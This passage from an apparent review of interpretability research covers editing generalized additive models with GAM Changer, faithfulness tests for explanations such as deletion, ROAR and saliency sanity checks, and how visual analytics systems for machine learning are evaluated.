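The repaired network trained successfully and misclassified 9.43% of the test images, compared with 11.33% for the original network, from before he changed the loss function. These two networks differ in their loss function as well as in batch normalization, so the difference in error doesn't measure the value of CNNVis. Adding batch normalization to the original network would have been a fairer comparison. Batch normalization was also a known remedy for training problems, so he might have tried it without the tool, but CNNVis did give him a specific diagnosis that accounted for all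 the symptoms.

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, appear to describe this result as a 9% reduction in error, although 9.43% was the remaining error. They reviewed 52 VIS4ML papers and found that authors often don't directly evaluate the improvements they aim for.

Another of the six researchers used CNNVis to compare networks of different sizes. A version with 20 convolutional layers instead of 10 had an error of 14.77%, and several of its consecutive layers had almost only positive weights. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so these layers together computed something close to a single linear function, and he judged them redundant. The original 10-layer network's lower error is consistent with this. A version four times as wide had an error of 12.33%, and many of its early neurons detected the same features. He said he had never been able to tell from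 accuracy alone which layer to narrow. The case study doesn't describe removing the redundant neurons and retraining.

### Editing a model with GAM Changer

With GAM Changer, the user repairs the model by redrawing part of it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built it for generalized additive models (GAMs), which have the form

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

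Each function fⱼ turns one feature into a score, and the model adds up the scores. For a yes-or-no prediction, the total is the logarithm of the odds. The bank's scorecard has the same structure, but a GAM can use any curve where the scorecard uses straight lines. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features. Because each curve is the model's actual calculation, not an approximation, a user can change it and know exactly how every prediction will change.

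The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, set it to zero, level it with a neighbouring value or replace it with a straight line. She can also prevent it from falling or prevent it from rising. If neighbouring scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and equal numbers of people have the middle two, the tool removes the dip by changing both to their average, 0.4. Otherwise, it weights the average by the number of people, so with 30 people at 0.5 and 10 at 0.3, both scores become 0.45.

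Wang and colleagues edited a model that predicts whether a patient will die from pneumonia, with advice from a physician on the team. They had 14,199 patient records, and the model had an AUC of 0.853, which is the probability that it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. The model predicted a sharp drop in risk after the age of 100. The physician saw no good evidence for this drop and feared that very old patients would miss out on care, so the team set their predicted risk to that of slightly younger people. They also smoothed a sudden jump in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87.

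The edit for people over 100 affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000. The model now wrongly predicted death for two of them who had survived, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The sample came from the training data, so this isn't an independent test.

The model also predicted that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma earlier and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore send home the people who most need this treatment. The team removed the effect of asthma from the model.

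The second model predicts whether a child should be treated for sepsis. The physician removed a peak in its risk curve at a body temperature of 96°F and a dip between 103 and 104°F because he could not explain either physiologically. For rapid breathing, he made the risk rise steadily but rejected a straight line, which would have erased a flat stretch at moderately fast rates. Moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

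Wang and colleagues report AUCs for both models before the edits but not after. They argue that safety in use matters more than accuracy on existing records, and they planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

### When the person editing is wrong

The main objection to editing is that the person editing the model may be mistaken. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. One curve showed that the predicted chance of repayment rises as debt goes from 0% to 3% of income, stays level until 8% and then falls. A suggested task in the study was to raise the score for people with very little debt.

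Five of the seven thought the curve made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of them still raised the score. One wanted a steady relationship and expected other features to capture experience, and the other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third said he would need to ask finance experts, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed its bumps. The finished model would therefore depend on who edited it, even among people who agreed on what the curve meant.

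One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, but the same objection applies because someone still has to decide which pattern to expect. Two participants already had to remove odd patterns at work because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and odd patterns are hard to explain. After such an edit, the explanation is both intuitive and faithful because the model itself has changed, though the edited model may predict repayment less well.

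GAM Changer has several checks against harmful edits:

- It recalculates accuracy after each edit, for everyone, for the people affected or for a chosen group such as women.
- It lists the features on which the affected people differ most from the rest. For the edit to the risk after 100, this showed that most of the affected patients were women.
- It records every edit with a note of the reasons, lets users undo it, and requires them to review all edits before saving the model.

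Accuracy for the people affected is the most informative of these measures, because two errors are easier to notice among 28 patients than among 5,000. But it can't distinguish a mistaken edit from a justified one. Patients with asthma did survive more often in the hospital's records, so removing the effect of asthma should make the model fit those records less well, even if it leads to better admission decisions. Accuracy would also fall if a physician wrongly removed a real protective effect. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need evidence about what happens to similar patients without the extra treatment.

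Subramonyam and Hullman likewise argue that, across VIS4ML, users often infer causes that nobody can verify without collecting more data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee protection against bias or deliberate manipulation, and call for guidelines on editing.

An edit can also be too broad even if the belief behind it is correct. If the bank used a GAM, the credit analyst would see a dip at zero in the curve for years in the current job, and could level it in seconds. Leveling it would help the self-employed people who left the field blank, but would also raise the scores of everyone who had just started a job, because the model receives the same zero for both groups. Marking the blanks as missing and retraining the model takes longer, but keeps the two groups separate in the data.

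### SAInT and XALIGN

Two recent systems aim to connect explanation and repair in a loop. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents one of them, SAInT, in which users train several models, explain the best one and use the results to choose features for the next round. For each feature, SAInT shows a first-order index, which is the share of the output's variation that the feature explains alone, and a total index, which also includes the feature's interactions with other features.

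People can use these numbers to find differences that average attributions hide. For the model f = 4·x₁·x₂ from the SHAP example, the first-order index of x₁ is 0, because knowing x₁ alone doesn't change the expected output, but its total index is 1. For g = 2·x₁ + 2·x₂, both indices of x₁ are 0.5. A chart of the two indices therefore distinguishes f from g.

Schuler demonstrates SAInT on data from 891 Titanic passengers. The fare and the number of parents or children aboard had the least influence on predicted survival, so she removed them and trained a new model. She writes that this helps the model focus on the most influential features, but does not report either model's accuracy.

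The chart also ranked sex low, although LIME identified it as one of the two strongest influences on the predictions for both passengers examined. SAInT stores sex as two columns, male and female. If the analysis varied these independently, it included passengers marked as both or neither, which may have distorted the ranking. A user who relied on the chart might have removed sex too, so Schuler's loop needs a comparison of test errors before and after each change.

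*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) extends the team's work on fishing vessels into a six-step workflow. As before, users compare a model's rules with attributions from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME and look for contradictions. They then use their knowledge of the subject to refine the data, the rules or the choice of explanation method. The earlier paper suggested that users could exclude a method that keeps conflicting with the others, but *XALIGN* treats such a conflict as a reason to investigate further.

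One demonstration uses a random forest that predicts credit risk with 75.67% accuracy on 300 test cases. All three attribution methods agreed about the effect of an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. The researchers advise caution about this feature. The contradiction may arise because the rule counts ignore how many cases each rule covers, as in the earlier study.

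Kathirgamanathan and colleagues leave refinement to future work, so their demonstrations include no repaired data or model to compare with the original. They asked three specialists to try XALIGN on a weather model. All three could identify the features behind a prediction and thought the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

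## How does explainable AI test an explanation?

Researchers can't tell from the specialists' answers about XALIGN whether its attributions were faithful, because people can follow an incorrect explanation as easily as a correct one. XAI researchers therefore use several kinds of test, most of which don't involve people.

### Tests with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided these tests into three levels, and later reviews still use this classification.

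In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the explanation. The bank could give half of its loan officers an explanation with each score and the other half only the score, then count how many mistaken refusals each group catches. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanations with ones that people have written for each other, which is a demanding standard.

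A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it, so that people without special training can take part. They might do one of three things:

- choose the better of two explanations
- predict the model's output from an input and an explanation
- say what would have to change in the input to get a different output

The last two tasks have correct answers. The first measures only which explanation people prefer.

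A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers calculate a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation or the change in a model's output when they remove the feature with the highest attribution. The calculation takes little enough effort to repeat for thousands of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or explanation. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments with people would be unethical.

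They associated application-grounded evaluation with visualization and HCI, whose researchers expect a system to succeed at its intended task. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) classifies two visual analytics tools as application-grounded, one of them designed with a hospital's medical team. Tests without people still dominate in XAI, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

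One reason to leave people out is that they can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the possible cases. Suppose a saliency map for the bank's house-value network colours the car outside. The network may really use the car, or the map may be wrong. If the map colours the roof instead, the network and the map may both be working properly, or the network may be using the car while a faulty method happens to colour the roof. The last case is more dangerous because the map would look fine to a loan officer.

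### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, researchers remove features from an input one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and record the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b + c, all three inputs equal 1, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. One explanation ranks the features a, b, c, and another ranks them c, b, a.

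| Features deleted | Output for the order a, b, c | Output for the order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve of these outputs. Researchers join the points with straight lines, add up the area and divide it by the area of the whole rectangle, which is 3 steps × 6 = 18. For the order a, b, c this gives

[(6 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2] / 18 = 7/18 ≈ 0.39

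and for the reverse order it gives 11/18 ≈ 0.61. The lower area marks the more faithful ranking. For this model, the areas for any order and its reverse add up to 1, so random rankings average 0.5.

*RISE* (2018) applied the test to images, where the features are pixels and the output is the probability of a class. It paired deletion with insertion, which adds pixels back in order of importance. For insertion, a larger area is better. In the example above, inserting a, b and c gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6 and an area of 0.61.

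*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross. It takes this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. That reading is exact only if the probability drops from 1 to 0 all at once, since a gradual decline can produce the same area.

The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. For the self-employed applicant with the false zero, setting years in the current job to 0 changes nothing, so the feature appears irrelevant. Replacing the zero with the average, say eight years, raises the score from 0.44 to 0.53. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this choice strongly affects how explanation methods rank in deletion and insertion tests.

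Images raise the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compared four ways to remove a region: painting it black, painting it white, filling it with the darkest value in the scan, and blocking it inside the network's attention layers. The black and white values lay outside the range of values in the test scans. Only blocking the region in the attention layers removes it from the calculation entirely, and this works only with transformer models.

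### Removing features and retraining

A scan with blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a model may perform much worse on such inputs because they are unfamiliar, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

In one test, a network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the photographs, and most of the original fall came from the network not having been trained on such images.

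Hooker and colleagues' alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers compute an explanation for every training and test image, remove the highest-ranked pixels from each image, and train a new network from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new network should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of explanation methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each condition.

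Three widely used methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking, though all three had seemed to work when tested without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. SmoothGrad did not, although it differs from SmoothGrad-Squared only in that it doesn't square the values before averaging them.

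Besides the computing time it takes, ROAR has the drawback of testing a new network instead of the one the explanation describes. Suppose the bank's data contain both yearly and monthly income, and the loan network uses only the yearly figure. An explanation that ranks yearly income first is correct. But if the bank deletes that column and retrains, the new network can use monthly income instead, and its accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and recommend removing pixels in several stages, so that accuracy falls when the last copy of the information is removed. The bank would then learn that income matters, but not which column the original network used.

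Their demonstration on artificial data has a related weakness. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they deleted the other 12 first, which they took as evidence that the ordinary deletion test is misleading. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 to estimate this noise and subtract it from the 4, so the original model probably did depend on the 12. A retrained model doesn't need the 12 because the 4 informative features are enough to cancel the noise. Deletion therefore measures what this model uses, while ROAR measures what any model of the same type could learn from the remaining data.

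Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed area. If an explanation accurately picks out a bird and the researchers paint those pixels grey, the bird-shaped patch can still reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured this effect and found that the shape held almost as much information about the class as the whole altered image. An explanation could therefore score badly because it is precise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another persistent bias, linked to how blurred an attribution map is. This could have affected the comparison by Hooker and colleagues, in which the two best methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

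*F-Fidelity* (2024) briefly trains the existing model further on inputs with random parts hidden, so that the model gets used to incomplete inputs, and then runs the deletion test. Hiding more of the input during this training helps the model cope with deletion, but makes its predictions agree less with those of the original. This method reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests the explanation on a slightly different model.

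Another approach starts with a model whose reasoning is known. The correct attributions for f = 3a + 2b + c are obvious, so researchers can compare an explanation with them directly. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies this idea in a collection of unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. It argues that without known answers, most measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. A method that fails on a simple model is clearly faulty, but one that passes may still fail on a network with millions of weights.

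### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may think it explains the network's answer "bird", even if the same outline would appear whatever the network had learned.

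"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two checks of whether a saliency map depends on the model. The first replaces a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images, so if its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, they can't explain how images relate to labels.

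Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It modifies the gradient by discarding negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that neither of the guided methods is suitable for debugging a model.

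The results for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input were less clear. For example, a row of four pixels might have the values (0, 1, 1, 0), where 0 is blank. If the trained network has gradients of (2, −1, 3, 1), multiplying them by the pixels gives (0, −1, 3, 0). If the randomized network has gradients of (−3, 2, −1, 4), the result is (0, 2, −1, 0). The signs have swapped, but both maps colour only the two middle pixels, because a blank pixel always gives zero. Anyone who looks only at the shape will think that randomizing the network did not change the explanation.

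Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that such results may reflect the task more than the method. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map could reasonably highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They created tasks in which the correct map should differ between the two. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes, in this case the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained ones. The evidence is a set of example maps, which is weaker than a similarity score over many images, but it shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned.

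Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two other problems. One lies in SSIM, a measure of image similarity that Adebayo and colleagues had used. Apart from small constants, one of its factors is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps and σ_AB is their covariance. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the factor is 0.5. Two maps of random dots have a covariance close to 0, so the factor is also close to 0, which is about the best possible result for this check. An explanation method can therefore improve its score by being noisy, and gradients are often noisy.

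The other problem is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights in the upper layers can make the network respond to it. A faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the change, so the two maps should partly agree in the early stages of the check. This doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed in the last stage, when Adebayo and colleagues had randomized the lower layers as well.

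Researchers still use the check, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes it as a complementary diagnostic and cites the criticism. In its test, after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized, the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This result justifies investigating SplitLRP further but, given the argument about lower layers, isn't enough to reject it.

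### What researchers test in practice

Many papers contain none of these tests. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%. Of the papers with user studies, 23% involved domain experts, or about 16 of the 312. The share with quantitative tests rose slightly over that period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

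Nauta and colleagues also divided explanation quality into twelve properties, such as correctness (their term for faithfulness), compactness, and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Most papers with quantitative tests measured only one or two of these properties. Researchers tested coherence more often than correctness.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for user studies. Of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, 253 also used terms that suggested human involvement, and only 128 (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people. Suh and colleagues counted any paper with the keywords, including many that may not introduce a method, and their search could miss studies described in other terms. The figure of 22% is therefore a better guide to how researchers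 test new methods, although it covers only leading conferences and ends in 2020.

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and concluded that the field still has no standard procedure. The choice of measure matters because the measures can contradict each other even when nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. An explanation gives high income as the reason for approval. One common measure, sufficiency, checks whether the decision stays the same when the model receives only the stated reason. High income is enough for approval, so the explanation gets the best possible score. Another measure, comprehensiveness, checks whether the decision changes when the stated reason is removed. The applicant would still be approved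 because of the guarantor, so the same explanation gets the worst score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines conflicts between these and other definitions of faithfulness.

Large benchmarks show that such conflicts are common. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 17 methods with 20 measures on 326,000 saliency maps. That study tested 7,560 combinations, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). Klein and colleagues warn of a high risk that conflicting measures will lead to unreliable rankings.

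*DocXEval* (2026), a more recent benchmark, covers models that interpret documents from both text and images. It ranks the methods for each combination of model and dataset, then averages the ranks. The averages varied considerably, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output, was among the best methods for faithfulness. This is partly expected, since a deletion test works in much the same way.

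The changing verdicts on two of the oldest methods illustrate the problem:

| Test | Plain gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks on standard tasks (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pass | Fail |
| Random weights on custom tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | Pass | Pass |
| Removing and retraining (Hooker and colleagues) | No better than random | No better than random |
| Occlusion (Binder and colleagues) | Worse than Guided Backpropagation | Better than plain gradients |
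| Most measures in *DocXEval* | Among the lowest | Among the lowest |

The studies used different networks and data, which could also explain why their results differ. Still, a researcher could find a published test to support either recommending or dismissing Guided Backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers use several measures and report where the measures disagree.

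### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation could do well on all these measures and still be of little use. A deletion test uses only the order of the features. For f = 3a + 2b + c, the attributions (3, 2, 1) and (300, 2, 1) both have an area of 0.39, but a reader of the second would think b and c hardly matter. Some measures, such as infidelity, do compare the size of the attributions with actual changes in the output.

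An explanation can correctly show how much each input matters and still leave out what people need to know. A map for the house-value network may correctly colour the roof, and the estimate may drop sharply when the bank hides the roof. The loan officer still doesn't know whether the network reacts to the roof's material, its condition or the solar panels on it, and an owner who wants a higher valuation doesn't know what to repair. A faithful ranking of the inputs also wouldn't reveal that the self-employed applicant's zero means the field was left blank.

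An explanation can also be faithful because it contains very little information. For example, "The network takes income into account" is true of every applicant but doesn't help explain the decision about any particular one. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) therefore scores faithfulness and informativeness separately. To score faithfulness, an automatic evaluator uses the explanation to predict what a model will do in situations that it hasn't seen, and the benchmark then runs the model to check. This is similar to the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for people. Each explanation is tested only on its own claims, so a cautious one can score well while covering little of the model's behaviour. For this reason, the paper recommends reading the two scores together. Informativeness measures how much an explanation contains that is relevant to a decision, but a person might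 still misunderstand the explanation or be unable to act on it.

Researchers would have to compare automatic scores with the results of experiments on people to find out which scores predict usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, where each cell records how well people perform that task with that method. Researchers could then look for the properties that make a method suit a task, and use those properties as proxies. They warned that filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

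## How does visual analytics test a system?

Visual analytics researchers often work in the kind of real applications that Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. They may spend a year with a system's future users and then watch them use it on their own data. But they rarely compare these users with people who do the same work without the system, so they learn more about how people use it than about how much it helps.

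Visual analytics researchers also test whole systems, which combine explanation methods with clustering, projections and linked charts. The deletion tests and sanity checks that XAI researchers use each examine a single explanation method. La Rosa and colleagues argue that researchers have to evaluate the whole visual analytics system, because wrong explanations can lead people who work with an AI system to make bad decisions.

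### Types of evaluation

Once the bank's developers have finished an interactive system for inspecting the loan network, the quickest way to test it is to write a usage scenario, which describes how an imaginary credit analyst uses the system to find the false zeros. The scenario shows that the charts can display the false zeros and that some sequence of clicks leads to them. Because the developers knew about the zeros when they wrote it, it doesn't show that a real analyst would find that sequence. The rejected student and the medical student in the demonstrations of DECE are both characters in usage scenarios.

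In a case study, a real analyst works on a real problem and the developers report what she does and finds. If she traces the low scores to blank fields and the bank's records confirm it, the developers have evidence that someone else can reach a correct conclusion with their system, but they don't know whether she needed the system to reach it. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, points out that case studies can't establish this kind of cause and effect. The researcher who diagnosed his stalled network with CNNVis had already tried and failed to do so with printed debugging information, so that case study has at least an informal comparison.

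Researchers don't always separate case studies from usage scenarios. *Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (2026), a survey of visualization in the humanities, counts usage scenarios as case studies but records whether domain experts, visualization experts or both carried them out. Readers need this information because a discovery by the system's own developers is weaker evidence than the same discovery by an outsider.

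In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they use the system. This helps developers find out where people get stuck and how they read a chart. For example, an analyst might say, "These people are close together, so they must have similar incomes," although the projection places people by their attributions. A record of her clicks would not reveal this misunderstanding. However, talking may change how people work, and participants can speak fluently and still be wrong.

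Questionnaires turn opinions into numbers. The System Usability Scale (SUS), for example, has five positive and five negative statements about a system, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). With r as the rating, the score is

SUS = 2.5 × [ Σ over positive statements (r − 1) + Σ over negative statements (5 − r) ]

If an analyst rates every positive statement 4 and every negative statement 2, the system scores 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75 out of 100, which the developers can compare with other systems' scores. But Zhang objects that such a score measures general usability and acceptance, and hardly captures whether people reason or decide better. For example, an analyst could give a 75 to a system that led her to a false conclusion.

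Researchers measure user performance by setting tasks with known answers and recording how many people solve them and how long they take. For example, the developers could plant a fault in the loan network and ask 40 analysts to find it, giving the new system to a random 20 and letting the others use their ordinary tools. If 15 people in the first group found the fault and only 6 in the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the developers could credit the system. Without the second group, they could not tell whether the system had helped.

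*Model Literacy* (2026) argues that evaluations can blame an interface for mistakes that come from misunderstanding the model behind it. A person may read ordinary scatterplots well but draw false conclusions from a t-SNE plot because they don't know how t-SNE positions the points. The developers might then redesign a good chart when they should have explained t-SNE. The data scientists who asked where the axes were in SUBPLEX had a similar misunderstanding.

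### How often researchers use each type

La Rosa and colleagues recorded how the developers of their 67 systems had evaluated them:

| Type | What it involves | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The developers demonstrate the system without participants | 31 |
| Case study | Experts use the system, and the paper reports their steps and discoveries | 24 |
| Case study with feedback | Participants use the system for a specific task and also comment on it | 11 |
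| User study with feedback | Participants think aloud while they solve tasks, with interviews before and after | 16 |
| Quantitative user study | Participants use the system and answer a questionnaire, and the results are numerical | 5 |

The numbers add up to more than 67 because some systems were evaluated in several ways. A usage scenario was the only evidence for 24 systems (36%). La Rosa and colleagues write that another five combined a scenario with another kind of evaluation, which would make 29 scenarios, but they list 31.

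The five quantitative studies covered systems for feature attribution or learned features, and none covered model behaviour. The survey counts any study with numerical results as quantitative, and those results could be ratings, so the five studies didn't necessarily measure how well people performed.

La Rosa and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with good practice in visual analytics, but they recommend involving more users, adopting XAI's criteria for the quality of explanations, and building benchmarks with shared data and tasks so that researchers can compare systems.

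Visual analytics as a whole shows a similar pattern. Zhang examined 230 papers on visual analytics systems from three major conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies and 32% used interviews, but fewer than 7% reported an experiment. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at 30 papers from one 2021 conference. In 22 of them, researchers observed real users, with an average of 4.7 people per paper. Three reported controlled experiments, with an average of 18 participants, and two recorded how well people performed a task. Yet 27 of the 30 papers listed their evaluation as a research contribution.

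Groups this small allow only weak conclusions. Suppose five experts try the bank's system and all find it useful. If only 55% of all such experts would find it useful, five chosen at random would still all do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with almost half of such experts not finding the system useful. The five are also rarely a random sample, because researchers tend to recruit people they already work with.

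Zhang attributes the lack of experiments mainly to the tasks. When asked to compare several AI models, some people will examine one model at a time and others one feature at a time. They may also differ in how many models they compare and when they consider the task finished. If researchers leave these choices open, differences between people can obscure the effect of the system. If researchers prescribe a method, some participants may fail because the method is unfamiliar to them.

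Random assignment would even out such differences in a large enough group, so part of the difficulty is finding enough qualified people. A bank may employ only a handful who understand its loan network. As a compromise, Zhang suggests testing a system's core tools separately. For example, the developers could check whether analysts notice the false zeros sooner in linked scatterplots than in a table. This would answer a smaller question clearly, but it wouldn't show whether the tools work well together.

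A system can also meet all its design requirements without helping anyone reason. Zhang collected 1,048 requirements from the 230 papers and found that about 56% concerned simple operations, such as filtering data or controlling a view. If the bank's developers set out to let analysts filter applicants by employment type, they can easily show that they succeeded, but this doesn't show whether the filter helps anyone find a fault in the network.

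### A close reading of 52 papers

Subramonyam and Hullman studied whether the evidence in VIS4ML papers supports their claims, which counts of methods don't show. They combined 259 papers from an earlier survey with 155 from a keyword search for 2020 to 2022. Of these 414 papers, they kept the 76 that presented an interactive visualization, explained how people could use it to change some part of a machine learning process, stated their design goals and included some form of evaluation. They then took a sample of 52, which includes LSTMVis, CNNVis, Summit, the What-If Tool, DECE and FeatureEnVi.

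The two researchers first read the same five papers and agreed on what to record. They then divided up the sample and spent two to three hours on each paper. They noted why its authors built the system, which experts they consulted and how they tested it. They also recorded each insight the paper described, the knowledge and data it depended on, and any action that followed. For CNNVis, one such action was adding batch normalization to the stalled network. Most papers had only one reader, and a second might have judged a few borderline cases differently.

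All 52 papers relied on case-study-style evidence, which Subramonyam and Hullman define to include stories about hypothetical users. About two-thirds added users' opinions, and ten measured an algorithm's performance. Only eight measured users' performance, for example by timing them or checking their answers. The selection criteria excluded papers without any evaluation, so measurements of users' performance are probably even rarer in the full literature.

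In 27 papers, someone acted on an insight by changing the data, the model or the training process. An expert did so in 15 of these papers, and only the authors did in the other 12. Another 15 papers merely suggested an action, and 10 described none. The actions ranged from correcting labels to removing layers from a network.

Nineteen of the 52 papers described or quantified how an action affected the modelling pipeline, the sequence of steps from preparing data to using a model. Most reported a change in accuracy or error. The other 33, or 63%, gave no concrete evidence that the system had affected the pipeline. Some of these had a narrower goal, such as interpretation or teaching, but most papers in the sample aimed for concrete improvements.

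Most papers also used data that machine learning researchers know well. Nine used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (a collection of small labelled images) and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Authors often supported a system by showing that it displayed a pattern others had already found. This is a reasonable first check, because a system that misses well-known patterns is unlikely to reveal new ones. But developers who know the pattern in advance may build charts that suit it and little else. The CNNVis team also found that MNIST was too simple to teach them much about diagnosing or refining a model.

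Forty papers drew on experts to decide what a system should do. Machine learning experts took part in 26 papers and experts in the field of application in five. The groups had 2 to 20 members, and in three papers the authors were the experts. Many papers didn't explain why the experts were chosen or what qualified them.

In several papers, the experts who helped design the system later evaluated the finished version. Suppose the credit analyst asks for a chart of scores against years in the current job, and the developers build it. If she finds it useful, they know they understood her request. But an analyst at another bank might need a different chart, and might struggle with a display that the first analyst had months to get used to. CNNVis had some of this problem, since some of the experts who guided its design were also co-authors.

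A system can also require knowledge that its stated audience lacks. Subramonyam and Hullman mention a paper whose hypothetical user was a domain expert unfamiliar with complex modelling techniques. To use the system, this expert would have needed to interpret residuals (the differences between predicted and actual values) and the weights of a model's parameters.

### Helping once and helping on average

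Subramonyam and Hullman mainly criticize authors for treating one successful case as evidence of a general benefit. They call a case study an existence proof because it shows that a system helped at least once. To show that it helps on average, researchers need many cases and a comparison with what experts do without it.

Suppose that in the experiment with 40 analysts, 12 people in each group had found the planted fault. The system would then have made no measurable difference to their success, but the developers could still write a truthful and detailed case study about any of the 12 who succeeded with it.

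A search for good examples makes the problem worse. If a system reveals something useful in a proportion p of datasets, and its developers try n of them, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

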